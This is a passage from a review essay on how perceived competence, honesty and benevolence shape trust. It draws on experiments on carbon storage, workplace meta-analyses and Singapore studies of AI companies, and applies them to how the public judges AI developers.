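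Industry might try to close the gap by talking about the environment. Terwel tested this with 78 students, who read part of a report in favour of carbon storage, supposedly written by a group of either environmental or industrial organisations. The report argued either that the new power plants would cause less acidification or that the technology would help Dutch exports. In a pilot study, 30 other students saw the arguments without a source and found them about equally credible and predictable.

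Students expected industry to care far more about money (6.13 out of 7) than about the environment (2.95), and expected the reverse of environmental groups. They trusted an organisation more when its argument fitted the motive they expected (4.12 against 3.55), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). They also rated the organisation as more honest in that case, and this effect was clearer (4.13 against 3.45).

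The last of the three studies had only 51 students but gave a stronger result. All the students read a report in which industrial organisations gave two arguments.

| Industry's two arguments | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Both economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Both messages that included an economic argument scored much higher on trust and honesty than the purely environmental one. Adding an environmental argument to the economic one made no significant difference to either score. Students apparently did not object to industry caring about the environment, as long as it did not hide its commercial interest.

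Perceived honesty explained the whole effect on trust in the study with 78 students and part of it in the one with 51. The trust and honesty scales may largely have measured the same impression, which weakens this evidence. Students rated whether the organisations were "trustworthy" on one scale and "honest" on the other, and in the larger study the two were closely related (a coefficient of 0.79), although a statistical test favoured treating them as separate.

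Terwel applies the finding to Shell's attempt in 1995 to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage structure, in the deep sea. Shell said that the environmental risks were negligible. Greenpeace called the plan dangerous and pointed out that it was cheap for Shell, and public opposition forced the company to find an alternative. Terwel thinks deep-sea disposal was probably the better option, and that more people would have accepted it if Shell had admitted that it would also save money. That may be right, but the finding comes from students who read a short text with no opponent in it, so it is weak evidence of how the public would respond when Greenpeace was campaigning against the plan.

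### Later tests of the finding

Every participant in these experiments read an argument, so the results cannot show whether commercial reasons gain trust or environmental ones lose it. *Sustainability or profitability?* (De Vries, Terwel and colleagues, 2015) included a group that was given no reason in the first of its three experiments on an invented oil company, Baptiste Oil and Gas, that was investing in carbon storage. Participants rated how far they thought the company was greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it was. They suspected greenwashing less when the company said it was investing for profit than when it gave an environmental reason or no reason. Across the three experiments, average suspicion was between 4.96 and 5.50 out of 7 after the environmental reason and between 3.43 and 3.65 after the commercial one. These differences are large, but the three experiments had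 only 157 participants in total.

Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway with a plan registered in advance. Of the 516 participants, about 175 were in the two groups that copied the original. The effect disappeared, with suspicion at 4.30 after the environmental reason and 4.41 after the commercial one, a difference of −0.09 standard deviations compared with 0.98 in the original. A second version, in which a construction company invested in carbon-negative concrete (which takes up more carbon than it emits), gave the same result.

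Løhre and colleagues also found that people liked the oil company more when it gave an environmental reason (4.51) than when it gave a commercial one (4.12). It scored 4.50 when it gave both.

The results were similar without the 47% of Norwegian participants who could not correctly say which reason the company had given, so their errors do not seem to explain the failed replication. Timing and place may have mattered more. The original researchers collected their data in the Netherlands in 2010, during a public dispute over a planned storage site in Barendrecht, and Norwegians may think better of oil companies because the companies are important to their economy. The original result could also have been a false positive. The Norwegian study measured greenwashing and liking, whereas Terwel had measured trust and honesty, so it does not directly refute the thesis. But it does make it hard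 to defend a general rule that companies should stress their commercial motives.

*Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry* (van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester, 2020) reports that when a company admitted a financial reason for a green project, people were less inclined to believe that it sincerely cared and more inclined to think that it was acting out of self-interest. Admitting that the law required the project also reduced belief in the company's sincerity, but did not make the company seem more self-interested.

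This and Terwel's result can both be true if people judge honesty and benevolence separately. A company that admits it expects to make money may seem more honest but less caring. Whether it gains trust overall would then depend on which of the two qualities its audience had doubted more. None of these experiments measured both qualities well enough to test this.

The audience's expectations also matter. Løhre and colleagues discuss 2016 research by Makov and Newman, in which people thought worse of green projects that were also profitable. The companies studied included Patagonia, a clothing brand known for environmental causes. Talk of profit may seem more out of character for Patagonia than for an oil company.

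### How far this applies to AI developers

If people expect AI developers to act mainly for themselves, as Terwel's respondents expected of industry, a developer that says it does its work only for the good of humanity may seem less honest than one that also mentions revenue. A developer known for public spirit could be more like Patagonia, and lose more by talking about money. AI companies' warnings about their own products are harder to classify, because they seem to go against the companies' commercial interest.

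This suspicion already has a name in AI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes "ethics-washing", in which a company uses ethics to help its reputation rather than to limit what it does. The nearest experiment, in Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's *AI-washing* (2025), instead tested claims about whether companies used AI. Its 401 participants judged a company more harshly when it falsely denied using AI than when it truthfully said it did not, whereas falsely boasting of AI made no difference. This fits the idea that people mind concealment in particular, though the claims were about what companies did and not why they did it.

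Some evidence from AI also supports the causal chain, though like Siegrist's it is correlational. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes research by Yang and colleagues in which people who trusted scientists to develop AI responsibly were more in favour of its development and saw its benefits more positively relative to its risks. Bullock and colleagues averaged answers about AI companies' benevolence, their competence and general trust in them into one score. People with higher scores were less inclined to support restrictions, but the combined score cannot show which belief was responsible.

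Terwel's experiments probably overstate how far a message could change opinions of a real AI developer. The students knew nothing about Organisation A except what they had just read, and an apparently neutral board had given a verdict on its honesty. People who have followed the news about an AI company already have an opinion of it, and they hear its critics and defenders disagree. Many have also tried its products, so they have some evidence of its competence, whereas no one could get such evidence about carbon storage. Terwel argues that students can acceptably stand in for the public because both groups knew equally little about carbon storage. This argument is weaker for AI because people's experience of it varies widely.

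The finding that perceived risks hardly affected acceptance is the least likely to carry over to AI. Terwel and colleagues note that the risks in their experiments could not have led to a catastrophe. People who think AI could cause a disaster may give risk much more weight, so a developer's competence at preventing accidents could matter more than competence did for carbon storage.

The safest message for a developer in these experiments is the one that mixes environmental and commercial motives. It earned the most trust in Leiden, and people in Norway liked the company about as much after this message as after the purely environmental one. But everybody already assumes a commercial motive, so a company gives up very little by admitting it, and a dishonest developer can do so as easily as an honest one. The admission is therefore poor evidence of honesty, even if it makes the developer seem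 more honest.

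## Whether people judge competence and intent separately

Terwel and colleagues varied what students read about an organisation's honesty, but they did not check whether those students then also thought it less competent. Polls about AI developers can also fail to separate the two judgements. Someone who says that AI companies can't control their models may have judged the engineering inadequate, or may think the companies are greedy and answer any question about them unfavourably. In the second case, the answer reflects distrust of the companies' intent, and better engineering will do little to change it.

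Masking could happen in three ways, each supported by some research. People may merge the two judgments into one general opinion of a company. They may see a more capable company as less caring. Or they may first decide whether a company means well, and then interpret its performance based on that decision.

### One general impression

The best evidence that people merge the two judgments comes from a survey about government. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003), in *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, asked people in Britain how well their government regulated five risks, including climate change, radioactive waste and genetically modified food. For each risk, answers about the government's competence, care and fairness mostly clustered together, while answers to sceptical statements about how it makes policy formed a second cluster.

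Poortinga and Pidgeon found the clusters with a form of factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying attitudes that could explain the answers to many questions. Suppose a survey has two questions about competence and two about honesty. If people's answers to one competence question predict their answers to the other well but their answers to the honesty questions badly, the analysis will produce two factors. If the answers to any one question predict the answers to the other three about equally well, one factor is enough. A question "loads" on a factor to the extent that its answers rise and fall with that factor.

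The usual explanation for a single large factor is the halo effect, in which an overall feeling about someone influences every judgment of that person's particular qualities. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009), in *You want to appear competent?*, credit the psychologist Edward Thorndike with first defining it, in 1920. A Briton who disliked the government could have rated it low on competence, care and fairness without knowing much about any of them.

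But the factory workers whom Mayer and Davis surveyed separated these grounds when judging their top management, as did the participants in the research by Landy and colleagues when judging individuals they knew. Both groups had some first-hand evidence, whereas few members of the public have watched a regulator handle radioactive waste. Perhaps people separate the judgments more when they know more about whom they are judging. The studies also used different questions and statistics, so this is only a guess. If it is right, opinions of AI developers should fall somewhere in between, because many people have used the products but very few know how the companies make decisions.

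### A trade-off between competence and warmth

A halo effect makes a company that seems good or bad in one respect seem the same in others. *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005) found the opposite when people compared two groups, with the group that seemed better on one dimension seeming worse on the other. Yzerbyt, a co-author of the experiments, describes them in *The Dimensional Compensation Model* (2018). Participants read 32 cards, each describing something that a member of an invented "Blue" or "Green" group had done. In one version, six of the eight behaviours relevant to competence made the Blue group look competent, while six of eight made the Green group look incompetent. Each group also had two favourable and two unfavourable cards on warmth. Participants sorted the cards, read them again, wrote a short description of each group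 and then rated both.

When the cards varied competence, participants rated the more competent group as less warm, although nothing on the cards supported this. When the cards varied warmth instead, they rated the warmer group as less competent. Participants who saw a bigger difference between the groups on one quality also saw a bigger difference in the opposite direction on the other. Researchers call this the compensation effect.

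The effect of competence on perceived warmth depended on whether participants had a second group to compare with. When they did, they rated the more competent group as less warm. Participants who read about only one group rated a competent group as slightly warmer than an incompetent one, which is a weak halo effect.

Kervyn and colleagues gave 79 students in Colorado evidence about the competence and warmth of two groups. Some students compared a competent but cold group with a warm but incompetent one. The rest compared a competent, warm group with an incompetent, cold one. The amount of favourable evidence on each quality was the same in both conditions.

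| Average rating (−4 to 4) | Group was low on the other quality | Group was high on the other quality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the competent group | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Warmth of the warm group | 3.07 | 2.46 |

A competent group therefore seemed almost a full point more competent if it was also unpleasant. A simple halo would have produced the reverse.

Later work showed that people can make such judgments without an explicit comparison. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues, 2016), 80 students read about one man who was described as "industrious" and given four other traits that made him seem either warm or cold. They rated the cold man's competence at 6.70 out of 9 and the warm man's at 6.13. A second experiment with 145 students found similar effects for both qualities. Kervyn and colleagues suggest that people silently compare an individual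 with the average person. The effect is modest, though, because the description changed perceived competence by only about half a point, compared with more than three points for perceived warmth. The four competence ratings in the first experiment were also not very consistent with one another.

The trade-off also seems peculiar to warmth and competence. When Yzerbyt, Kervyn de Meerendré and Judd varied one of these and asked participants how healthy the groups were, they found a halo effect instead, with the group that ranked higher on the varied quality also judged healthier. The trade-off can also disappear when people have a stake in the result. In an experiment that Yzerbyt describes, participants belonged to one of the two groups. They made the trade-off only if the groups clearly differed on the quality that the researchers had varied and were not in conflict. When the groups were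 in conflict and did not clearly differ, participants favoured their own group on both warmth and competence.

This effect could matter for AI developers because people often compare them with each other. A company that talks a lot about safety might seem less capable than a rival, and one that boasts of its models' power might seem less caring, even without evidence for either judgment. A poll that asks about several companies together might then find that the ones rated more competent are rated less benevolent, even if a poll about a single company finds that the two ratings rise together. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about people and social groups.

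Warmth is different from honesty. To measure warmth, Judd and colleagues asked participants how sociable, caring, insensitive and unfriendly each group was. Caring is close to benevolence, but none of the four traits concerns integrity. For morality, Stellar and Willer found the opposite pattern, since people thought less of someone's competence after learning that this person had behaved unethically. Being curt may therefore make a chief executive seem slightly more competent, but being caught lying probably won't.

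A recent chatbot study offers little support for the idea that warmth and competence trade off in building trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to a chatbot instructed to show low, medium or high warmth and low, medium or high competence, in all nine combinations. Going from low to high competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, and going from low to high warmth raised it by 0.6. The two did not interact, so warmth helped about as much when the chatbot was competent as when it wasn't. If warmth had made the chatbot seem much less competent, trust should have fallen.

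An earlier study, *The silicon service spectrum* (2024), used people's votes between pairs of answers from 17 chatbots in spring 2023 and found that the warmest chatbots were of middling competence. This pattern across products does not show that seeing more of one quality made people see less of the other. Neither study measured opinions of the companies.

### Intent first

Earle and Siegrist (2006), in *Morality Information, Performance Information, and the Distinction Between Trust and Confidence*, distinguish between trust in a party whose values seem to match one's own and confidence in a party whose record is good. They argue that information about morality takes precedence because people use it to interpret information about performance. For example, if an AI developer reports half as many security incidents as the year before, readers who think well of its motives may conclude that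 its security has improved, while others may suspect that it left some incidents out.

The idea that people judge intent first is more specific than a halo effect, in which a good impression of any trait can improve judgments of the others. For example, a brilliant product might make its maker seem honest. If people judge intent first, their beliefs about intent should affect their beliefs about competence more than the other way around. Many apparent doubts about an AI developer's skill would then really be doubts about its motives, and the reverse would be rare.

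In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, accusing the accountant Ballou of cheating lowered her competence rating by 1.9 points, and accusing her of ignorance lowered her integrity rating by 1.8. Since the two effects were about equal, this looks more like a general halo than like intent coming first. The evidence is rough, though, because the pilot was small and the damage to Ballou's perceived competence did not appear in the main experiment, where she replied to the accusation of cheating.

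Some of the influence of intent on perceived competence may be reasonable rather than a halo effect. Outsiders learn about a developer's safety methods largely from the developer. If a company would report success whatever its tests found, its report is no evidence that a method works. A reader who distrusts the company is therefore right to rate its proven competence lower.

By the same reasoning, beliefs about intent should affect perceived competence most where the company is the only source of evidence, as with its internal safety tests. They should matter less for how well a chatbot writes, which users can judge for themselves. Under a general halo effect, distrust of a company's intent would lower ratings of both. Researchers could therefore try to distinguish these explanations by asking about the two kinds of competence separately in a survey, though users who dislike a company may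 also notice its chatbot's mistakes more.

Zheng et al. (2023), in *When does competence matter*, treat character as affecting how much competence counts towards trust. A person can believe that a dishonest company is highly competent and trust it less for that reason, as the formula in the first section implies. There is no masking in this case, because the company's perceived competence stays the same and only its value to the person judging changes. Researchers sometimes treat this finding as evidence for the priority of intent, but it concerns a different question. Zheng et al. also suggest that reassuring circumstances can substitute for good character. If so, strict outside control of an AI developer might make its competence welcome even to people who think badly of it.

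### What trust depends on in 132 samples

The largest body of evidence on how competence, benevolence and integrity relate to each other as grounds for trust comes from workplaces. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined results from 132 independent samples of adults in work settings. They left out measures of trust that asked about any of the three grounds, since the overlap in questions would itself have produced a correlation.

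| Ground | Correlation with trust | Correlation with trust in leaders | Separate weight in predicting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Among people who perceive the same benevolence and integrity and are equally trusting by temperament, those who perceive one standard deviation more competence have, on average, 0.39 standard deviations more trust. This figure is the separate weight of competence. The weights of benevolence and integrity, calculated in the same way, add up to about the same amount (0.41). All three weights were statistically significant, so each perception helps to predict trust even when the other two are known.

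The three grounds also correlate strongly with each other (0.62 for competence and benevolence, 0.66 for competence and integrity, and 0.68 for benevolence and integrity). Their separate weights are therefore sensitive to small changes in the data, because the analysis has to split their shared predictive power among them. A rough recalculation that ignores temperament gives weights for everyone of 0.38 for competence, 0.27 for benevolence and 0.19 for integrity. Using the correlations with trust for leaders only, and leaving the correlations among the grounds unchanged, gives 0.36, 0.21 and 0.29. Integrity overtakes benevolence mainly because its correlation with trust is 0.67 for leaders, compared with 0.62 for everyone.

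The figures for leaders are probably more relevant to AI developers than those for coworkers, because developers have power over people who cannot easily check on them. Colquitt and colleagues found that integrity was much more closely related to trust in leaders than to trust in coworkers (0.67 against 0.13), and suggest that fairness and promise-keeping matter more where one side has authority over the other. However, only four samples concerned coworkers' integrity, and their results varied widely.

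A ground for trust can be important and still have a low weight if people's opinions on it barely differ. If every employee of a firm thinks the boss is honest, opinions of the boss's honesty can't explain why some employees trust the boss more than others do, even though all of them would stop trusting a boss they caught stealing. In the hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues, integrity had twice the weight of competence, perhaps partly because only half the participants heard an accusation of fraud. In a poll about AI companies, competence could look unimportant because nearly everyone thinks the companies are good at building models.

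Colquitt and colleagues also warn that many of the studies measured everything in one survey of the same people, which can inflate the correlations, and that most cannot show what caused what. For example, employees may credit a manager with skill and kindness because they already trust that manager.

### Why correlated answers can still be separate judgments

Perceived competence and integrity correlate at 0.66, which means they have only about 44% of their variation in common. If the ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 27% of people will give above-average ratings on one and below-average ratings on the other. Colquitt and colleagues corrected the correlation for the unreliability of the questionnaires, so random error should not account for most of that disagreement.

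Nor does the shared part have to come from confusion. People's height correlates with their shoe size, and nobody mistakes one for the other. Well-run companies may in fact be both more competent and more honest, in which case accurate judges would give correlated answers. Some people are also more generous with high scores than others. Suppose that two people rate three AI developers, with these invented results:

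| Developer | Generous rater: competence / intent | Harsh rater: competence / intent |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7 / 5 | 4 / 2 |
| Y | 6 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Z | 5 / 7 | 2 / 4 |

Both raters distinguish competence from intent. Each rates the most competent developer worst on intent and the least competent one best. Yet across all six pairs of ratings, competence and intent correlate at 0.54, which could be mistaken for a halo effect.

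In the first study of *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* (Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt, 2019), 68 people rated 50 photographs of faces for intelligence and for warmth, finishing all the faces on one quality before starting on the other. Raters who gave higher average scores for intelligence also gave higher average scores for warmth. Faces with higher average intelligence scores also had higher average warmth scores, by about 0.4 points for each point of intelligence.

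In the second study, 33 other people rated each face for both intelligence and warmth before going on to the next. Raters who gave higher scores for one quality again tended to give higher scores for the other. But the faces that seemed more intelligent on average seemed less warm. When the researchers pooled all the ratings, these two patterns nearly cancelled out, and intelligence and warmth appeared unrelated.

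These studies were small and used strangers' faces, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two procedures, so the reversal could have some other cause. Still, they are a good reason to distrust any single correlation between perceived competence and perceived intent. Such a correlation may combine differences between respondents with differences between companies, and the layout of the questionnaire may affect the differences between companies. Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey also has the problem of differences between respondents. It examined how answers varied from person to person, so its general factor could partly reflect some people's readiness to agree with anything favourable about the government.

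### How to detect masking

The most direct way to test whether people judge competence and intent separately is to change the evidence about one, hold the evidence about the other fixed, and measure both judgments. Participants might read about an invented AI developer whose model leaked private data, in versions that vary whether its engineers had the skills to prevent the leak and whether its managers had put users' privacy ahead of profit. With all four combinations, researchers could see whether the facts about the managers change what people think of the engineers, and the reverse. Kim and colleagues came close to this with Ballou by measuring both competence and integrity after each charge. Studies that measure only general trust or acceptance, like the experiments on carbon storage, can show that both kinds of evidence matter but cannot detect masking.

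It is hard to write a text that changes only how competent a company seems or only how well-meaning it seems. If managers ignored a warning, readers may reasonably infer that the company is badly run as well as careless of its users. To distinguish this kind of inference from a general halo effect, researchers can also ask about a quality unrelated to the story, such as the look of the company's app. If bad news about motives lowers that rating too, there is probably a halo effect. If it lowers only the rating of safety engineering, readers may be drawing a sensible inference.

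Researchers could also recruit people who say that a developer can't control its models, then show some of them strong independent evidence of its technical skill and others strong evidence of its good intent. If their doubt is about competence, the evidence of skill should reduce it more. If the evidence of good intent works better, the stated doubt probably came from an unstated one about intent. Asking people directly why they are worried is simpler, but someone who strongly dislikes a company can easily justify that dislike with a technical reason.

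Researchers studying opinions of real companies need the same people to rate several developers, so that they can tell whether high ratings come from generous respondents or well-regarded companies, as Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt did. That works better with 50 faces than with AI developers, because most people could probably name only a handful, and a pattern across five or six companies may be due to chance. Surveying the same respondents before and after a piece of news partly gets around this. If a developer breaks a promise and people then rate its engineering lower, although its engineering has not changed, that is a sign of masking. But news about real companies rarely bears on intent alone, and a comparison group that has not heard it may be hard to find.

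Any of these designs needs a larger sample than a study that only tests whether bad news reduces trust. Spillover from one judgment to the other will often be smaller than the direct effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. An experiment with 20 people in each group could easily miss the spillover, and researchers might then conclude that people judge competence and intent separately when the study was too small to tell.

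## A Singapore experiment on what makes an AI company trusted

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, had enough participants to detect quite small effects. However, they could not check for masking because they recorded only one overall grade for each company. Their experiment is still useful because it varied features of AI companies rather than of chatbots, energy firms or job applicants.

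In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore rated fictional AI companies. They answered invitations in Telegram groups for research volunteers and took part online in return for a voucher. Their average age was 32, and about two-thirds had tertiary education.

### Five features at three levels

Bedué and Fritzsche had interviewed industry decision-makers about what makes people trust AI, and divided competence, benevolence and integrity into a dozen narrower features. Prissé and colleagues chose five of these. They classed data quality, reliability and transparency as competence, adherence to standards as integrity, and a company's attention to society and to its customers as benevolence.

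Five features with three levels each made 243 possible companies. Each description consisted only of five sentences, one per feature. Each participant graded 40 companies. The first 13 were practice, though participants did not know this, and the other 27 counted, for a total of 16,200 grades. The table gives the wording of each level and how much it added to the grade compared with the worst level.

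| Feature | Worst level | Middle level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "no explanations" of how its AI works | "selective explanations" (+0.87) | "full explanations" (+1.82) |
| Benevolence | does not envision "the benefits of its technology for society" and ignores customer feedback | envisions the benefits but ignores feedback (+0.69) | envisions the benefits and uses feedback (+1.52) |
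| Standards | "internal standards" | "national industry-specific standards" (+0.47) | "international industry-specific standards" (+0.62) |
| Data | a "limited amount" from public sources | a "large amount" from public sources (+0.43) | a "limited amount" designed for the task (+0.02) |
| Reliability | works in "standard environments" | also in "certain complex environments" (+0.12) | also in "a variety of complex environments" (+0.14) |

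These amounts come from a regression, which finds the amounts that best fit all 16,200 grades. It starts with 2.865, the grade of a company at the worst level on every feature, and adds a fixed amount for each feature at a better level. Because the descriptions combined the features in every possible way, the amount for full explanations compares companies that were on average alike in the other four features. The article does not state the ends of the grade scale, so the amounts are more informative compared with each other than on their own.

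A company at the worst level on every attribute has a predicted grade of 2.865. If its technology is highly reliable, meaning that it copes with a variety of complex environments rather than only standard ones, the grade rises by 0.140 to about 3.0. If the company instead has a vision of how its technology benefits society and listens to its customers, the grade rises by 1.524 to about 4.4. Even a partial explanation of the technology raised the predicted grade six times as much as high reliability did.

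The effect of high reliability was statistically significant, and its true size is probably between 0.05 and 0.23. In the 13 practice ratings, however, the effect was slightly negative and not significant, while full explanations already added 1.73. When people first encountered these companies, they apparently gave them no credit for coping with complex environments.

A price list assumes that each feature is worth the same to every company. When Prissé and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that benevolence and transparency reinforced each other by 0.40. With everything else at the worst level, the best level of benevolence added 1.18 for a company that explained nothing and 1.57 for one that explained everything. Prissé and colleagues infer that people believe a company's fine words more when its actions support them. Partial explanations lost about 0.21 of their value in a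 company with moderate reliability, and as much again in one with a large public dataset. They suggest that people suspect a company that discloses selectively of hiding something. (Their text describes the combination with a large dataset as favourable, but their own estimate is negative.)

In the second part of the experiment, participants made 20 choices between two companies, each time picking the one they trusted more. Each company was at the middle level on every feature except one. In half the pairs, those two features were at their best level, and in the other half they were at their worst.

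| Feature that stood out | Chosen when at its best | Chosen when at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 72% | 37% |
| Benevolence | 65% | 51% |
| Standards | 58% | 40% |
| Reliability | 38% | 64% |
| Data | 17% | 58% |

A higher figure in the last column means that participants minded the flaw less. They minded least when a company had only basic reliability and most when it explained nothing. 80% of participants chose a company that explained everything over one that was highly reliable.

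The two parts of the experiment give different results for standards. Based on the grades, falling to the worst level should hurt a company more on benevolence (0.69) than on standards (0.47). But when participants had to choose, 56% preferred the company with no vision and no interest in feedback to the one with only internal rules. The order of the middle features therefore depends on the method, but poor reliability hurts a company under both.

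### Whether competence hardly matters

Prissé and colleagues conclude that people want evidence of a company's goodwill and assume that its technology will be good enough for them. Even the least reliable company in the experiment made technology that worked in ordinary conditions, which is the main reason the results don't support the stronger claim that the public hardly cares about an AI company's competence.

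The size of an effect in such a study depends on how far apart the levels are. If the worst company's model had answered one in five ordinary questions wrongly, reliability might have counted for far more. In the Dutch research on carbon storage, where the weaker organisation really lacked knowledge, the gap in trust was 1.7 points out of seven.

The same Singapore team provides some evidence of this kind in *AI You Can Trust* (2025), the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities' summary of this and related experiments for general readers. In the games it describes, people could entrust money to an AI player. They trusted a generous player 28% more than a fair but self-serving one, and 55% more than an unpredictable one. They therefore trusted the self-serving player about a fifth more than the unpredictable one. Unpredictability is not quite the same as incompetence, but people evidently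 stop taking reliability for granted when they see that an AI lacks it.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested a much lower level of competence. In their game, 400 US residents decided how many of ten tokens to send to another player, either a human or an AI agent. Under the rules, the researchers tripled the tokens sent, and the other player chose how many to return. A short description rated that player's skill at either 1 or 10 out of 10, and said that the player wanted what was best either for the participant or for itself. Each participant met only one such player, so the results compare different groups of people. Participants sent an average of 5.56 tokens to players rated 10 for skill and 4.89 to those rated 1. They sent 6.31 to players described as well-meaning and 4.16 to those described as self-interested.

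Each participant met only one such player, so different people faced the experts and the hopeless players. Participants sent an average of 5.56 tokens to experts and 4.89 to hopeless players. The gap was larger between well-meaning players, who received 6.31, and self-interested ones, who received 4.16.

Intent therefore mattered about three times as much as skill, even when skill was very poor. But sending money back takes goodwill and hardly any skill. In the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, where people held a conversation instead of risking tokens, competence had by far the larger effect. How much competence matters probably depends on what people need from the other party. A developer whose model could cause an accident needs a lot of skill to prevent one.

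Performance may also affect how much people want explanations. Researchers at Penn State built a fake dating website and found that users' trust in its algorithm and curiosity about how it worked depended on whether the results met their expectations. Participants in the Singapore experiment did not see a product succeed or fail.

The five features also left out safety. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports a March 2026 survey in which 2,012 US adults ranked priorities for corporate AI. The top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. A company needs both competence and good intent to do all three. In an August survey reported in Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, people who supported a pause in AI development were asked what they most wanted companies to address. Privacy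 and security came first (21%), followed by safety and loss of control (20%) and the accuracy and reliability of AI's answers (16%).

### What the features measured

In the Singapore experiment, "benevolence" combined envisioning how a technology will benefit society, which accounted for 0.69 of the 1.52 points, with using customers' feedback, which accounted for the other 0.83. The first takes foresight, which is partly a skill, and a company that cares only about sales would also use feedback. No description mentioned a company giving up profit to protect anybody, or harming people who were not its customers. The worst company was indifferent rather than malicious, and a company that follows its own internal standards isn't necessarily dishonest. The experiment therefore left out very bad intent as well as very bad engineering.

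Transparency is the bigger problem, because it had the largest effect and could count as either competence or benevolence. Bedué and Fritzsche used the word to mean how well a company understands how its own technology makes decisions, which is a kind of competence. Participants read only that the company "provides full explanations", and many may have taken this as a sign of honesty. If the largest gain from each feature is added up, the totals for competence and benevolence depend heavily on which of the two includes transparency.

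| Ground | Total gain if transparency is competence | Total gain if transparency is integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.39 | 0.57 |
| Benevolence | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 2.44 |

Competence was the most important of the three grounds under Prissé and colleagues' own classification, but it becomes the least important if people take explanations as a sign of honesty. The single grade can't show which reading is right, and explanations could also have improved every impression of the company at once through a halo effect. Transparency may also be separate from both competence and honesty. When Goh and Ho held six focus groups in Singapore about organisations that introduce AI for self-driving vehicles, participants brought up public communication in addition to the core grounds for trust.

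The Lee Kuan Yew Centre's summary adds that explaining builds trust, whether or not people understand the explanation. That may be true, but the experiment did not test it, because the descriptions contained no explanations. The summary also reports that 72% "preferred explainability" while 17% thought data quality important. These figures are shares of paired choices, not of people. The data figure is low partly because participants preferred a large public dataset to the small specialised one that the researchers had ranked above it.

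### Transparency as a signal

Participants had little reason to doubt the descriptions, because the researchers wrote them. Real companies describe themselves, and a company's claim that it explains how its AI works is weak evidence until somebody checks the explanations. Full disclosure can be a credible sign of a careful developer, because a careless one has more flaws to reveal. Prissé and colleagues say full disclosure is rare because rivals would copy what they learned, but that risk applies to careful and careless developers alike. A careless developer can hide its flaws by explaining selectively, yet participants gave selective explanations almost half as much credit as full ones.

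In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) showed participants in the United States (270) and China (275) a blog post by an invented firm, BrightPathAI. One version named its data sources, admitted known limitations, linked to user forums and described an independent ethics board and a way to appeal. The other praised the product and promised responsible innovation without any detail. Americans rated the transparency of the detailed post at 5.86 out of 7 and that of the vague one at 4.54. The vague post's score is still above the midpoint, so at least some Americans seem to give a company credit for platitudes. Chinese participants rated the vague post lower, at 3.96.

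The detailed post made people more ready to use the product. In both countries, this was because they felt better informed and thought the company more accountable. Feeling invited to take part had no significant separate effect, which is hard to reconcile with the value that people in Singapore placed on customer feedback. However, the posts varied all three factors together, so their separate effects could only be estimated statistically. The measure of readiness also included whether people understood what the product was for, and a more informative post would improve that understanding even if trust stayed the same.

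After Xu and Dong accounted for these three perceptions, the detailed post made Americans slightly less willing to use the product (−0.31 on a seven-point scale), perhaps because the admitted limitations put some of them off. The gains through the three perceptions outweighed this, leaving a net benefit of about 0.66.

Transparency may increase trust most among people who already dislike AI. Park and Yoon (2025), in *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms*, found that a negative attitude to AI reduced trust in the parent company less when its algorithm was transparent, particularly among people who were more involved in the issue.

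Outside rules can also reassure people. *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility* (Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who worried about AI were less willing to share data with a service chatbot, but the worry mattered less when the firm signalled that it complied with the European Union's AI Act. The signal also made customers feel less vulnerable. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, some of this may be reliance on the regulator rather than trust in the firm. The same could be true of the Singapore results, since most of the gain from standards there came from replacing internal rules with national ones.

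Surveys are less encouraging about transparency. In *What Companies Need to Know About AI's Trust Problem*, a report by the reputation consultancy Caliber, only 25% of respondents agreed that people are more likely to trust a company that is transparent about how it uses AI, while 31% disagreed and 39% were neutral. Among those aged 18 to 24, 19% agreed and 36% disagreed. Caliber takes disagreement to mean that transparency makes no difference, but some who disagreed may trust a transparent company less.

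A small group of participants who responded strongly can't easily explain the gap between this survey and the Singapore experiment. If only a quarter of participants had cared about full explanations, they would have had to raise their grades by more than seven points on average to produce the overall average increase of 1.82. The two studies asked different people about different things, and Caliber's question covered any company that uses AI. People are also often poor at predicting what would change their minds. Credibility is probably part of the reason too, because a survey respondent may picture a press release, while the Singapore participants read a plain statement of fact. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found that only 13% of US adults agreed that American AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products.

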